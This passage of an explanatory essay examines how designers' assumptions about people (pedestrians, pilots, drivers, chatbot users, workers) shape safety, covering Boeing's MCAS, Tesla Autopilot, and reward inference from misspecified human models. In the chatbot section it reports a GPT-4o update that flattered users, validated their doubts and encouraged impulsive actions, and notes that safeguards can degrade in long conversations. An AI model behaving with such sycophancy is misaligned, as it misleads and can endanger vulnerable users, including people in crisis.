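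There is a good case for starting from responsibility. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees with the RSS researchers that no car can guarantee safety by its own behavior, and argues that avoiding every situation where others could cause a crash is neither possible nor meaningful. A car that stopped at every green light in case someone ran the red would be useless, and possibly dangerous. Rules that a court can check also help after a crash, since *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes compliance with them as strong evidence that a car acted responsibly.

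The main objection is that people can still be harmed in crashes for which the car is not to blame. Graubohm and colleagues write that RSS primarily aims to exclude responsibility, and does not show that the remaining risk is reasonable. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* describes a related method that calculates where other road users could go, but leaves out behavior that would make them solely responsible for a crash. The planner therefore treats such behavior as having zero probability, so people who break the rules lose protection because of a judgment about fault, even if they break them often.

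Under Mobileye's conditions for a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area, a car can be free of blame even when it is going too fast to prevent harm. As Graubohm and colleagues report them, the car is not responsible if it stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian becomes visible and its average speed from then until the impact is lower than the pedestrian's. Suppose the car stops accelerating in time and averages 8 km/h. It is responsible for hitting a child who walked out at 5 km/h, but not one who ran out at 10 km/h. The running child gives the car less time to stop, so the car would have to approach more slowly to prevent harm, yet the conditions allow it to approach faster.

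In practice, a car that followed these conditions would still protect many children. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that it might have to drive below 10 km/h near parked cars, although Mobileye elsewhere rejects very low speeds as "too defensive". RSS also requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. That rule would have required Uber's car to brake for Herzberg, wherever she was crossing. RSS is weaker on how fast to drive before anyone is in sight, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it may be unclear who is responsible for a collision involving a blocked view.

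*Assume-guarantee contracts*, a tool from software and control engineering, can account for people who break the law. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe each car by what it assumes about others and what it guarantees in return. The guarantees hold only while the assumptions do, as in Jackson's formula for requirements. In their basic contract, the car assumes that other road users often obey traffic laws but sometimes don't, and that they never make a collision inevitable. The car guarantees that it will never make a collision inevitable either. It also guarantees that it will obey the law unless that would lead to an unavoidable collision or it can safely break the law to get out of a deadlock, and neither exception would cover Tesla's rolling stops.

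The contract assumes that pedestrians will jaywalk in ordinary ways, which is better than treating jaywalking as the pedestrian's fault. It works less well for the child behind the parked car. If she runs out half a second before the car arrives, a collision may be inevitable, so the assumption about others fails and the car's guarantees no longer apply. But the collision is inevitable partly because of the car's speed, and the contract doesn't determine whether the child's action or the car's speed made it so.

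Contracts work better between automated cars because their makers can agree on terms, but these contracts can still fail if a car acts on a false belief. In an example from Phan-Minh and colleagues, two cars approach an intersection with different predictions of how long the yellow light will last. Each acts correctly given its own prediction and assumes the other shares it, and they collide.

### Should pedestrians adapt to the cars?

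People could be asked to avoid behavior that self-driving cars can't handle. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng proposed this in 2018, when the self-driving company Drive.ai was about to start a service in Frisco, Texas. In *Self-driving cars are here*, he wrote that a car's safety depends partly on the people around it, and asked residents to use the roads lawfully and be considerate of self-driving cars. When a reporter asked about a pedestrian on a pogo stick, Ng replied that the industry should work with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", rather than build AI to solve the pogo stick problem.

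The roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted that reply in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* and objected that the cars had been promised to eliminate traffic deaths, but now would do so only if everyone else changed their behavior. If asking people to obey the law were enough, he wrote, governments could end drunk driving today. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who studies AI, told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was redefining the goal to make the job easier. He said that if safety requires separating vehicles from people, trains already do that. Uber and Waymo told the newspaper that they aimed to handle the world as it is.

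Ng also cited past adaptation, telling the Los Angeles Times that people had learned not to stand in front of trains and that they drive carefully around school buses because children may dart out. The second example works against him, because the drivers adapted to the children. The newspaper also reported a claim that awareness campaigns in the 1960s helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Germany from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. Cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved greatly over those decades, so the figures are weak evidence of the campaigns' effect.

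Other parts of Ng's plan required less of pedestrians. Drive.ai painted its cars bright orange, fitted them with screens that could show people what the car was doing, and restricted them to chosen routes. Restricting the routes is a sensible way to make an assumption true, because a company can avoid streets where people often do things its cars can't handle, without having to change anyone's habits.

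Pedestrians' habits can be hard to change. Strong Towns' *The Cult of the Fantasy Pedestrian* describes a street in Springfield, Massachusetts, where visitors routinely cross mid-block between the library and its parking lot. In December 2014, a driver killed a seven-year-old girl there. The city added plants and fencing to discourage crossing, but many people still crossed, and in 2019 its public works director rejected a crosswalk at the spot as unsafe. Strong Towns, which campaigns for safer streets, argues that officials who plan for perfectly law-abiding pedestrians are in effect putting drivers' convenience above pedestrians' lives, a priority almost none of them would defend aloud. One street can't show how well barriers work in general, but in this case the city knew people were crossing mid-block and still designed the street as if they wouldn't.

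### What the law lets drivers expect

In asking for lawful behavior, Ng treats the law as fixed, but legislators have changed it to suit cars before. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States only because carmakers lobbied for it in the early 1920s, largely to head off strict speed limits and other rules that might hurt sales.

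Some places have since relaxed their jaywalking laws. Since 2023, police in California have been able to stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. In 2024, New York City's council passed a law that legalized crossing outside crosswalks and against the signal. Neither change gives pedestrians crossing mid-block the right of way over traffic. But a designer in New York can no longer treat mid-block crossing as a violation that most people will avoid, and asking pedestrians to obey the law would not keep them at the crosswalk.

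Under the *principle of trust* in German law, drivers may generally assume that others will follow the rules, and need not expect people on the sidewalk to run into the road without warning. According to Graubohm and colleagues, the principle applies only to adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgment. Traffic rules also require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help.

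This is a better basis for design than assuming that everyone will obey the law, because it requires less of people who are less able to follow the rules. It is also harder to implement, because the car has to distinguish children from adults. A detector trained on the nuScenes benchmark can't do this, since the benchmark merges them into one category, and no sensor can determine the age of someone hidden from view. Graubohm and colleagues observe that even prudent human drivers usually pass parked cars without slowing much, so the law's caution about children has only a limited effect on how people drive.

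### Will pedestrians take advantage?

A car designed to expect frequent rule-breaking may encourage more of it. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, used game theory to make this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). People usually hesitate to step in front of a moving car because the driver might be distracted, drunk or aggressive. If they know a driverless car will always yield, they can cross whenever they like.

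Suppose a pedestrian values the time saved by crossing now at 1 and the harm of being hit at 10,000. On average, she gains by crossing if the chance that the car won't stop is less than 1 in 10,000. So the more reliably cars stop, the more people have a reason to step out. Millard-Ball thought this could make cities friendlier to pedestrians, but could also slow driverless cars so much that fewer people would want them. Templeton, in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities*, makes a similar prediction and adds that a timid car could not operate at all in some cities.

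The Los Angeles Times reported in 2018 that people routinely pranked Waymo's cars by repeatedly stepping in front of them. But Waymo's long record of driverless miles suggests that pedestrians have not made the service unworkable where it operates. The argument also assumes that people know which cars are driverless and trust them to stop, but many may still be unwilling to risk their lives.

A designer could discourage people from exploiting the car by making it yield less readily, but this would work only if the car sometimes failed to yield. It would then also fail to yield to people who had no intention of exploiting it, including children and anyone who had not seen it, which would be much worse than losing some time to pranksters.

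### Differences between places

A limit on expected rule-breaking that suits one city may be wrong in another. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) collects figures on how often pedestrians break the rules. In Changsha, 18.5 percent of 31,649 pedestrians ran red lights. In Lille, France, a third did. In a 2014 poll, only 13 percent of Americans said they had never jaywalked.

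The review attributes frequent violations in China to low education and poor awareness of the rules, but its own figures don't show that pedestrians there break them unusually often. The studies it covers used different methods, so their results can't be used to rank countries. A company that based its limits on national reputation might make its vehicles too cautious in Changsha and not cautious enough in Lille.

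Within a city, behavior also varies with who else is there. Wang and colleagues report that in Yulin, 23 percent of people crossing alone ran the red light, compared with 30 percent of those in groups. Software that forecasts each pedestrian separately would miss this difference. When a group steps out together, the people in front can also hide those behind them from the car.

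## What do designers assume about operators and users?

Unlike pedestrians, operators and users have usually had training, read instructions or accepted terms of service, so designers have more reason to expect them to behave as planned. But people who know the rules still get distracted, misread alarms and use products in ways the makers did not intend.

### Why reliable machines get poor supervision

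Many automated systems rely on a person to notice when the machine fails and take over, as Uber's self-driving test car did when it crashed in Tempe. This is a weak safeguard because of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automation less closely as we come to trust it, which the NTSB cited after the crash.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch an automated system's failures. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were supposed to catch the faults the routine missed. They caught about a third of them when the routine's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, participants had only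 the gauges to watch and monitored them well. This suggests that participants in the first experiment could have seen the faults but had shifted their attention to steering and managing fuel.

That comparison was between steady and unsteady machines. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, instead varied the level of reliability and found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. A likely reason is that checking a very reliable machine almost never turns up a fault, and skipping the check has no visible consequence until the machine fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

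A safety calculation goes wrong if it treats the operator's vigilance as fixed. Suppose a machine fails r times in 1,000 hours and its operator misses a share m of the failures, which leaves

r · m

failures that nobody handles. With 10 failures and a miss rate of 20 percent, that is 2. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable and expect the result to fall to 0.2. But if rarer failures raise the miss rate to 70 percent, the result is 0.7. The new machine is still safer than the old one, which is a fair argument for improving it, but it is three and a half times as dangerous as the engineers calculated.

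### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Assumptions about operators can also fail when the operators are paying close attention. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after takeoff, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the airplane's nose down. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, but Boeing's safety assessment depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond to it.

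In manual flight, MCAS pushed the nose down when either of the airplane's two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the high reading persisted.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations from September 2019, lists four assumptions that Boeing used when it assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake:

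- Pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. Boeing relied on them when it rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating determined how strict the safety requirements were for everything that supported MCAS.

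Boeing tested how pilots responded in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail, as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the controls getting heavier and tell that the nose was dropping. But Boeing didn't simulate the faults that might set MCAS off, such as a bad sensor. In the real flights, the bad sensor also triggered a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also had a general caution alert.

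In the notation of probability, the simulator tests bore on

P(correct response | MCAS activates)

while the safety of the airplane depended on

P(correct response | MCAS activates, stick shaker, conflicting airspeed and altitude)

and Boeing had no test of the second.

Lion Air's airplane had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew, so there are three responses to compare.

| Flight | Difference between sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
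|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered several movements, cut the electric trim, restored it, cut it again and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered two movements, then apparently cut the electric trim and later restored it | 157 people died |

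The first crew's success shows that pilots could find the solution, as Boeing expected, but it took them time. The Ethiopian flight casts the most doubt on relying on better instructions. In an emergency directive four months earlier, the FAA had described the symptoms and told pilots to cut the electric trim and leave it off. The flight data suggest that the crew cut it, but the stabilizer was still set to push the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

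Boeing had written down its assumptions, and its regulator had accepted them, but nobody had stated that they depended on the pilots having only one problem to diagnose. A joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted the FAA to have Boeing revisit each case where the company had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Boeing should consider every alert that could accompany the fault, then change the design, procedures or training as needed. The FAA should require the same of other airliner makers and notify regulators abroad. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into its certification rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit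 tools that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound together, and to require that such tools be installed.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers get far less training than pilots. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarizes an investigation of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use. The agency set aside 489 of them, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering.

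Many of the drivers who hit something in front of them had plenty of warning. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of these crashes. In 59 of them it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. In 135 incidents where the agency could examine the driver's reaction, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

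These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement. Autopilot checked mainly whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, so the safeguard against inattention itself depended on the assumption that someone touching the wheel is watching the road.

NHTSA thought other features also made inattention more likely. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and shut the steering function off if they persisted, whereas competing systems paused and then resumed. Its name also suggests a car that drives itself, while competitors used words such as "assist". Drivers could also switch off Autopilot's steering without realizing it while cruise control maintained the car's speed. This apparently happened in 55 of the crashes that NHTSA analyzed in detail, and 43 of those cars crashed within five seconds.

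In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to update their software. The update enlarged alerts on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they turned on Autopilot, and suspended repeat offenders from using it for a week. It also added an option that made an accidental override turn off cruise control as well as automated steering, so the car would slow noticeably.

Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars with the new software, and its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the agency's tests. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when the warnings began. The option for accidental overrides was off by default on cars already on the road, and a driver could change the setting while driving. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA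 Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, said Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

The tests are better evidence than the crash counts, which can't show whether the update helped. The later count was twenty crashes in about four and a half months, or between four and five a month, compared with about 18 a month of the same three types in the year to August 2023. But the later count was preliminary, covered only cars that already had the update, and didn't include the number of miles driven. The number of updated cars doesn't show whether the update helped either, though it had reached 98.8 percent of the recalled vehicles by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

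More recent evidence shows that the behavior persists. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, in which people appear to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Videos people happen to post can't establish how common this is. Some of the drivers may also have been using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which the 2023 recall did not cover.

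### Whose fault is predictable inattention?

Tesla maintains that both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. On this view, a driver who looks away has misused the car. The argument has some force, because most of the drivers in the frontal crashes NHTSA examined could have braked in time, and a driver who falls asleep has broken a clear rule. A company held responsible for every ignored instruction might also withhold features that help careful drivers.

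NHTSA nevertheless called the misuse "foreseeable" and found that Autopilot's controls were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. The number of attention lapses across a large fleet is predictable, even though any single lapse is hard to predict. If drivers looked away for a dangerously long time once in 1,000 hours, and 2 million cars each spent an hour a day on Autopilot, there would be 2,000 dangerous lapses every day. Although Tesla can't make any particular driver more conscientious, it can change the monitoring in every car with one update. Other carmakers had already chosen stricter combinations of monitoring and automation, and NHTSA described Tesla as an "industry outlier".

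A user and a manufacturer can share the blame for an accident. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver was using Autopilot and had bent down to find his phone.

The NTSB divided the causes similarly after two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. In the Philadelphia crash, it blamed the driver's impairment and distraction, which it linked to overreliance on the system. The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and the agency found that Ford had contributed by letting the system run at excessive speed. According to Collision Repair Mag, the agency also found that Ford's driver monitoring did not effectively counter distraction and that drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking.

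Ford replied that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the NTSB objected to what Ford had specified. Better monitoring also has limits, since a camera that catches a driver looking at a phone can't make a drunk driver able to drive safely.

In a survey covered by Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features as bigger risks to road safety than mechanical problems. The ranking does not show who should reduce these risks. Designers need to know which change would prevent the most crashes, and that depends little on whether the driver is to blame.

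### Chatbots and the typical user

Chatbot users don't need a license, and most of them never read a manual. They also differ far more than drivers do in what they want. Developers train chatbots partly on *preference data*, records of which answers people preferred. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and training then steers the chatbot toward answers that score well. A small group has little influence on the result, as with wheelchair users in the driving datasets.

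*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

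The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI also acknowledged that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, so an assumption about what people would ask had become false after the product's release.

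A trial of this kind is bad at detecting harm to a small group. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version and 150 of them are in a suicidal crisis. If the new version turned all 150 from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would fall by only 0.15 percentage points. Users who are harmed might not even be dissatisfied. A man who believes his neighbors are spying on him may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees, and his rating would count in favor of the answer that harmed him.

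### Long conversations and people in crisis

Designers who rely on short tests also assume that a chatbot that behaves well in a few exchanges will behave well in a few hundred. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI stated that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but eventually give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

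Long conversations would be riskier even without any degradation. If a safeguard works with probability s at each exchange and the exchanges are independent, it works throughout n exchanges with probability

sⁿ

If each exchange independently has a probability s = 0.999 of avoiding failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.5 percent over 5 exchanges and 39 percent over 500. Testers can produce long conversations cheaply with a user simulator, a program that plays the human, but the results are useful only if the simulator behaves like the people at risk.

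*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Although users in crisis are a small percentage of the total, some of them use ChatGPT every day. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because many people have these problems without ever using a chatbot.

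In the same publication, OpenAI reported results for a new version of GPT-5, which it had revised with the help of more than 170 mental health clinicians. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91 percent of the new version's answers met OpenAI's standards, up from 77 percent for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that the update had reduced substandard answers in real conversations about suicide by 65 percent, and that reliability stayed above 95 percent in long conversations.

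These are substantial gains, but they don't measure what happened to the people who received the answers. OpenAI also wrote the standards, which leave room for disagreement. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and may be notified if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if a parent knows about the account and the teenager agrees to link it. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which users were under 18 from signals such as the hours when they were active, and gave those users a more restricted version. An adult who is active at the hours typical of a teenager may get that version by mistake, but can restore full access by verifying their age. Mistaking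 a teenager for an adult is more dangerous, but OpenAI is less likely to hear about it because the teenager has no reason to complain.

Plaintiffs have alleged much more than the company has acknowledged. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in court that November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and that any harm came at least partly from his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

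Once OpenAI had counted the users who showed signs of suicidal planning, it could no longer call such use "unforeseeable" in general. Those later figures don't show what it could have foreseen in April 2025, or whether its safeguards were adequate then. The terms of service don't settle those questions either, because a rule against unsupervised use by teenagers is a weak reason to expect that teenagers won't use the product unsupervised.

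### Foreseeable misuse in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". A provider therefore can't dismiss a risk merely because the user ignored the instructions. Unlike the IEEE's definition for automated driving, the Act's definition doesn't mention a measurable rate, so it leaves open how common a behavior has to be to count as reasonably foreseeable.

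Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They must reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. Because design comes first, a provider can't substitute a warning in the manual for a feasible design change. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

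The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This is probably one of its weaker safeguards, because awareness is unlikely to cure automation complacency if practice doesn't.

Few of these duties would have applied to Boeing, Tesla or OpenAI. Aircraft and cars come under separate EU safety legislation, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk just because some of its users are vulnerable. But the duties do cover many systems for hiring and managing workers.

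### Wrong assumptions about workers

Workers who adapt to a badly designed system often have no choice about using it. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which workers did extra labor to make up for AI that didn't work as intended. They suggest that developers' flawed assumptions about workers' needs may explain this. Their own study, which didn't measure extra labor, compared how AI behaved in 214 workplace incidents from a public database, mostly drawn from news reports, with what 202 workers wanted from AI for the same kinds of tasks.

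A language model classified the reports by whether the AI had shown a trait that workers didn't want, and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this measure, such traits contributed to 179 of the incidents, or 84 percent. Researchers checked samples of the classifications and agreed with nearly all of them.

That percentage is less informative than it sounds, because many of these incidents show that the AI worked badly, not that anyone had a mistaken belief about workers. The most common mismatch was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". In the legal cases, software that invented court rulings counted as "imaginative" when lawyers wanted it to be "practical", but its designers did not believe that lawyers wanted fictitious rulings.

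De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute about three-quarters of the mismatches to developers. They inferred this from a survey of 197 US developers, who may not have worked on any of the systems involved. The survey is reasonable evidence that developers tend to favor speed and workers tend to favor explanations, but it can't show what the builders of a particular system believed.

Amazon used software to manage delivery drivers in its Flex program and to decide whom to dismiss, based largely on punctuality. Drivers lost their jobs over delays caused by traffic, weather or complicated routes. The design makes sense if late drivers are usually careless. A manager who knew the route could have recognized the exceptions, but the software processed most cases with little or no human review.

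## What if a system infers people's goals from a wrong model of behavior?

Amazon's software treated late deliveries as a sign of a careless driver, although traffic could also explain them. Programs that use *reward inference* risk the same kind of mistake. They observe someone's choices and infer the preferences that would explain them, which requires a model of how preferences lead to choices. A false belief about people can have the same effect as a wrong objective in a car's planner, but in reward inference it can produce a wrong objective, because the program may go on to pursue whatever it has inferred.

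### From choices to preferences

If a program assumes that people always choose what is best for them, a single slip makes it conclude that someone prefers the worse option. Many researchers therefore use noisy rationality, in which

P(a) ∝ exp(β · u(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that a person chooses option a, u(a) is how much she values it, and exp is the exponential function. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call β the rationality constant in *Human irrationality*. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more reliably.

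With only two options, the formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [u(A) − u(B)]))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Chatbot developers use it to turn people's recorded choices between pairs of answers into scores, picking the scores that make those choices most likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as the standard approach.

Suppose a traveler takes route A on 80 percent of days and route B on the other 20 percent. With β = 1, a program infers that she values A more than B by

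ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

But suppose that B often closes for repairs, and that on only a quarter of days does she know it is open. On the other days she takes A without considering B. All her trips on B fall within that quarter, so she took B 80 percent of the time when she knew she had a choice. The same formula now gives a preference of 1.39 for B. If she knew B was open on 40 percent of days instead, she chose each route equally often when she knew she had a choice, and she has no preference. In both cases, the program's original figure resulted from her not knowing that B was open, not from a preference for A. Watching her for ten more years wouldn't correct this error. It would only make the program more certain that she takes A on 80 percent of days.

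*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman and colleagues on what happens when a program is wrong about the options a person was choosing from. In some cases, this mistake had a catastrophic effect on the preferences the program inferred.

### Why behavior alone can't separate goals from biases

A program that knew exactly how the traveler behaves in every situation still couldn't work out what she wants without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by dividing a person into two parts. The reward function R states how much she values each action in each situation. The planner p is the rule that turns any reward function into behavior, so it contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes.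 A program that observes her behavior π has to find a pair that satisfies

p(R) = π

Many pairs do. Take a man who drives to work by route A every morning.

| What he values | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| A more than B | Picks the best option | Takes A |
| B more than A | Picks the worst option | Takes A |
| Neither | Takes A whatever he values | Takes A |

All three explanations predict that he will take A tomorrow, so watching tomorrow's trip won't help us choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can fit any behavior, given a suitable planner. Without assumptions about the planner, a machine that tries to help him may therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits everything he has done.

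Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, doesn't work here. A program that picks the worst option is about as short as one that picks the best, because it only has to reverse a sign. A realistic account of the man would be longer than any row in the table, since it would have to state how strongly each of his biases affects him. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last point as a conjecture, and their results on simplicity depend on measuring it in a "reasonable" programming language. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

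Modest extra assumptions can help, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Assuming that people rarely pick the worst option rules out the second row of the table. Asking the man about his route could settle the rest, if the program also assumes that people usually answer such questions honestly. Engineers can't set a commuter's probabilities the way they can when testing a car's planner, so reward inference always depends on some assumption about behavior, though its designers can choose whether to write that assumption down.

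### How much damage does a wrong model do?

Researchers can't easily measure this with real people, because nobody has an independent record of what people want. Chan and colleagues instead simulated people with biases such as optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness, and measured how much probability a program assigned to their true preferences. The program did far worse when it assumed noisy rationality than when it had the right model of their behavior. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial guess. This can happen because an initial guess spreads probability over many possibilities, while a wrong model can concentrate it on a false one.

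In one simulation, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because she had not looked far enough ahead to find a more distant one. A program that assumed noisy rationality would infer that the distant reward was not much better.

The biases themselves did much less damage. With the right model, the program sometimes learned more from biased people than from rational ones. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in the same way whether or not they cared strongly about speed, so the program could learn almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed and merged if they didn't. In many cases, a program that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed people were noisily rational.

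Habits are a particular problem for noisy rationality, because it treats each choice as independent. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who walks the same route to work for four days, although another is better. A program that models her as noisily rational, given the value of each route, still predicts with high confidence that she will take the better one on the fifth day.

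Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assumes that people choose whole patterns of behavior. The probability of a pattern π is

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the pattern can be expected to bring. Four days on one route now make a fifth more likely. They tested the idea on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. Their model predicted real players' actions far better than noisy rationality did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. In some settings, noisy rationality did no better than random guessing.

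The program in the experiment already had the players' goal, so the experiment tested prediction, not reward inference. But habits should mislead reward inference too. Suppose a program is inferring whether a commuter values route A more than route B by 1, or the reverse. With β = 1, each trip on A is about 2.7 times more likely if she prefers A. After 20 trips on A, the program calculates that the whole series is almost 500 million times more likely if she prefers A. But if she picked the route once and never reconsidered, she made only one choice, and the factor should still be 2.7.

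### Does a better model always help?

No model of people will ever be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the preferences a program infers. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, the researchers can always construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is extremely close to the assumed model but whose preferences the program gets badly wrong. They change this person's behavior only at the exact actions the program recorded. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a dataset so precisely.

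Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the inferred preferences is no more than

(2 / c) · D

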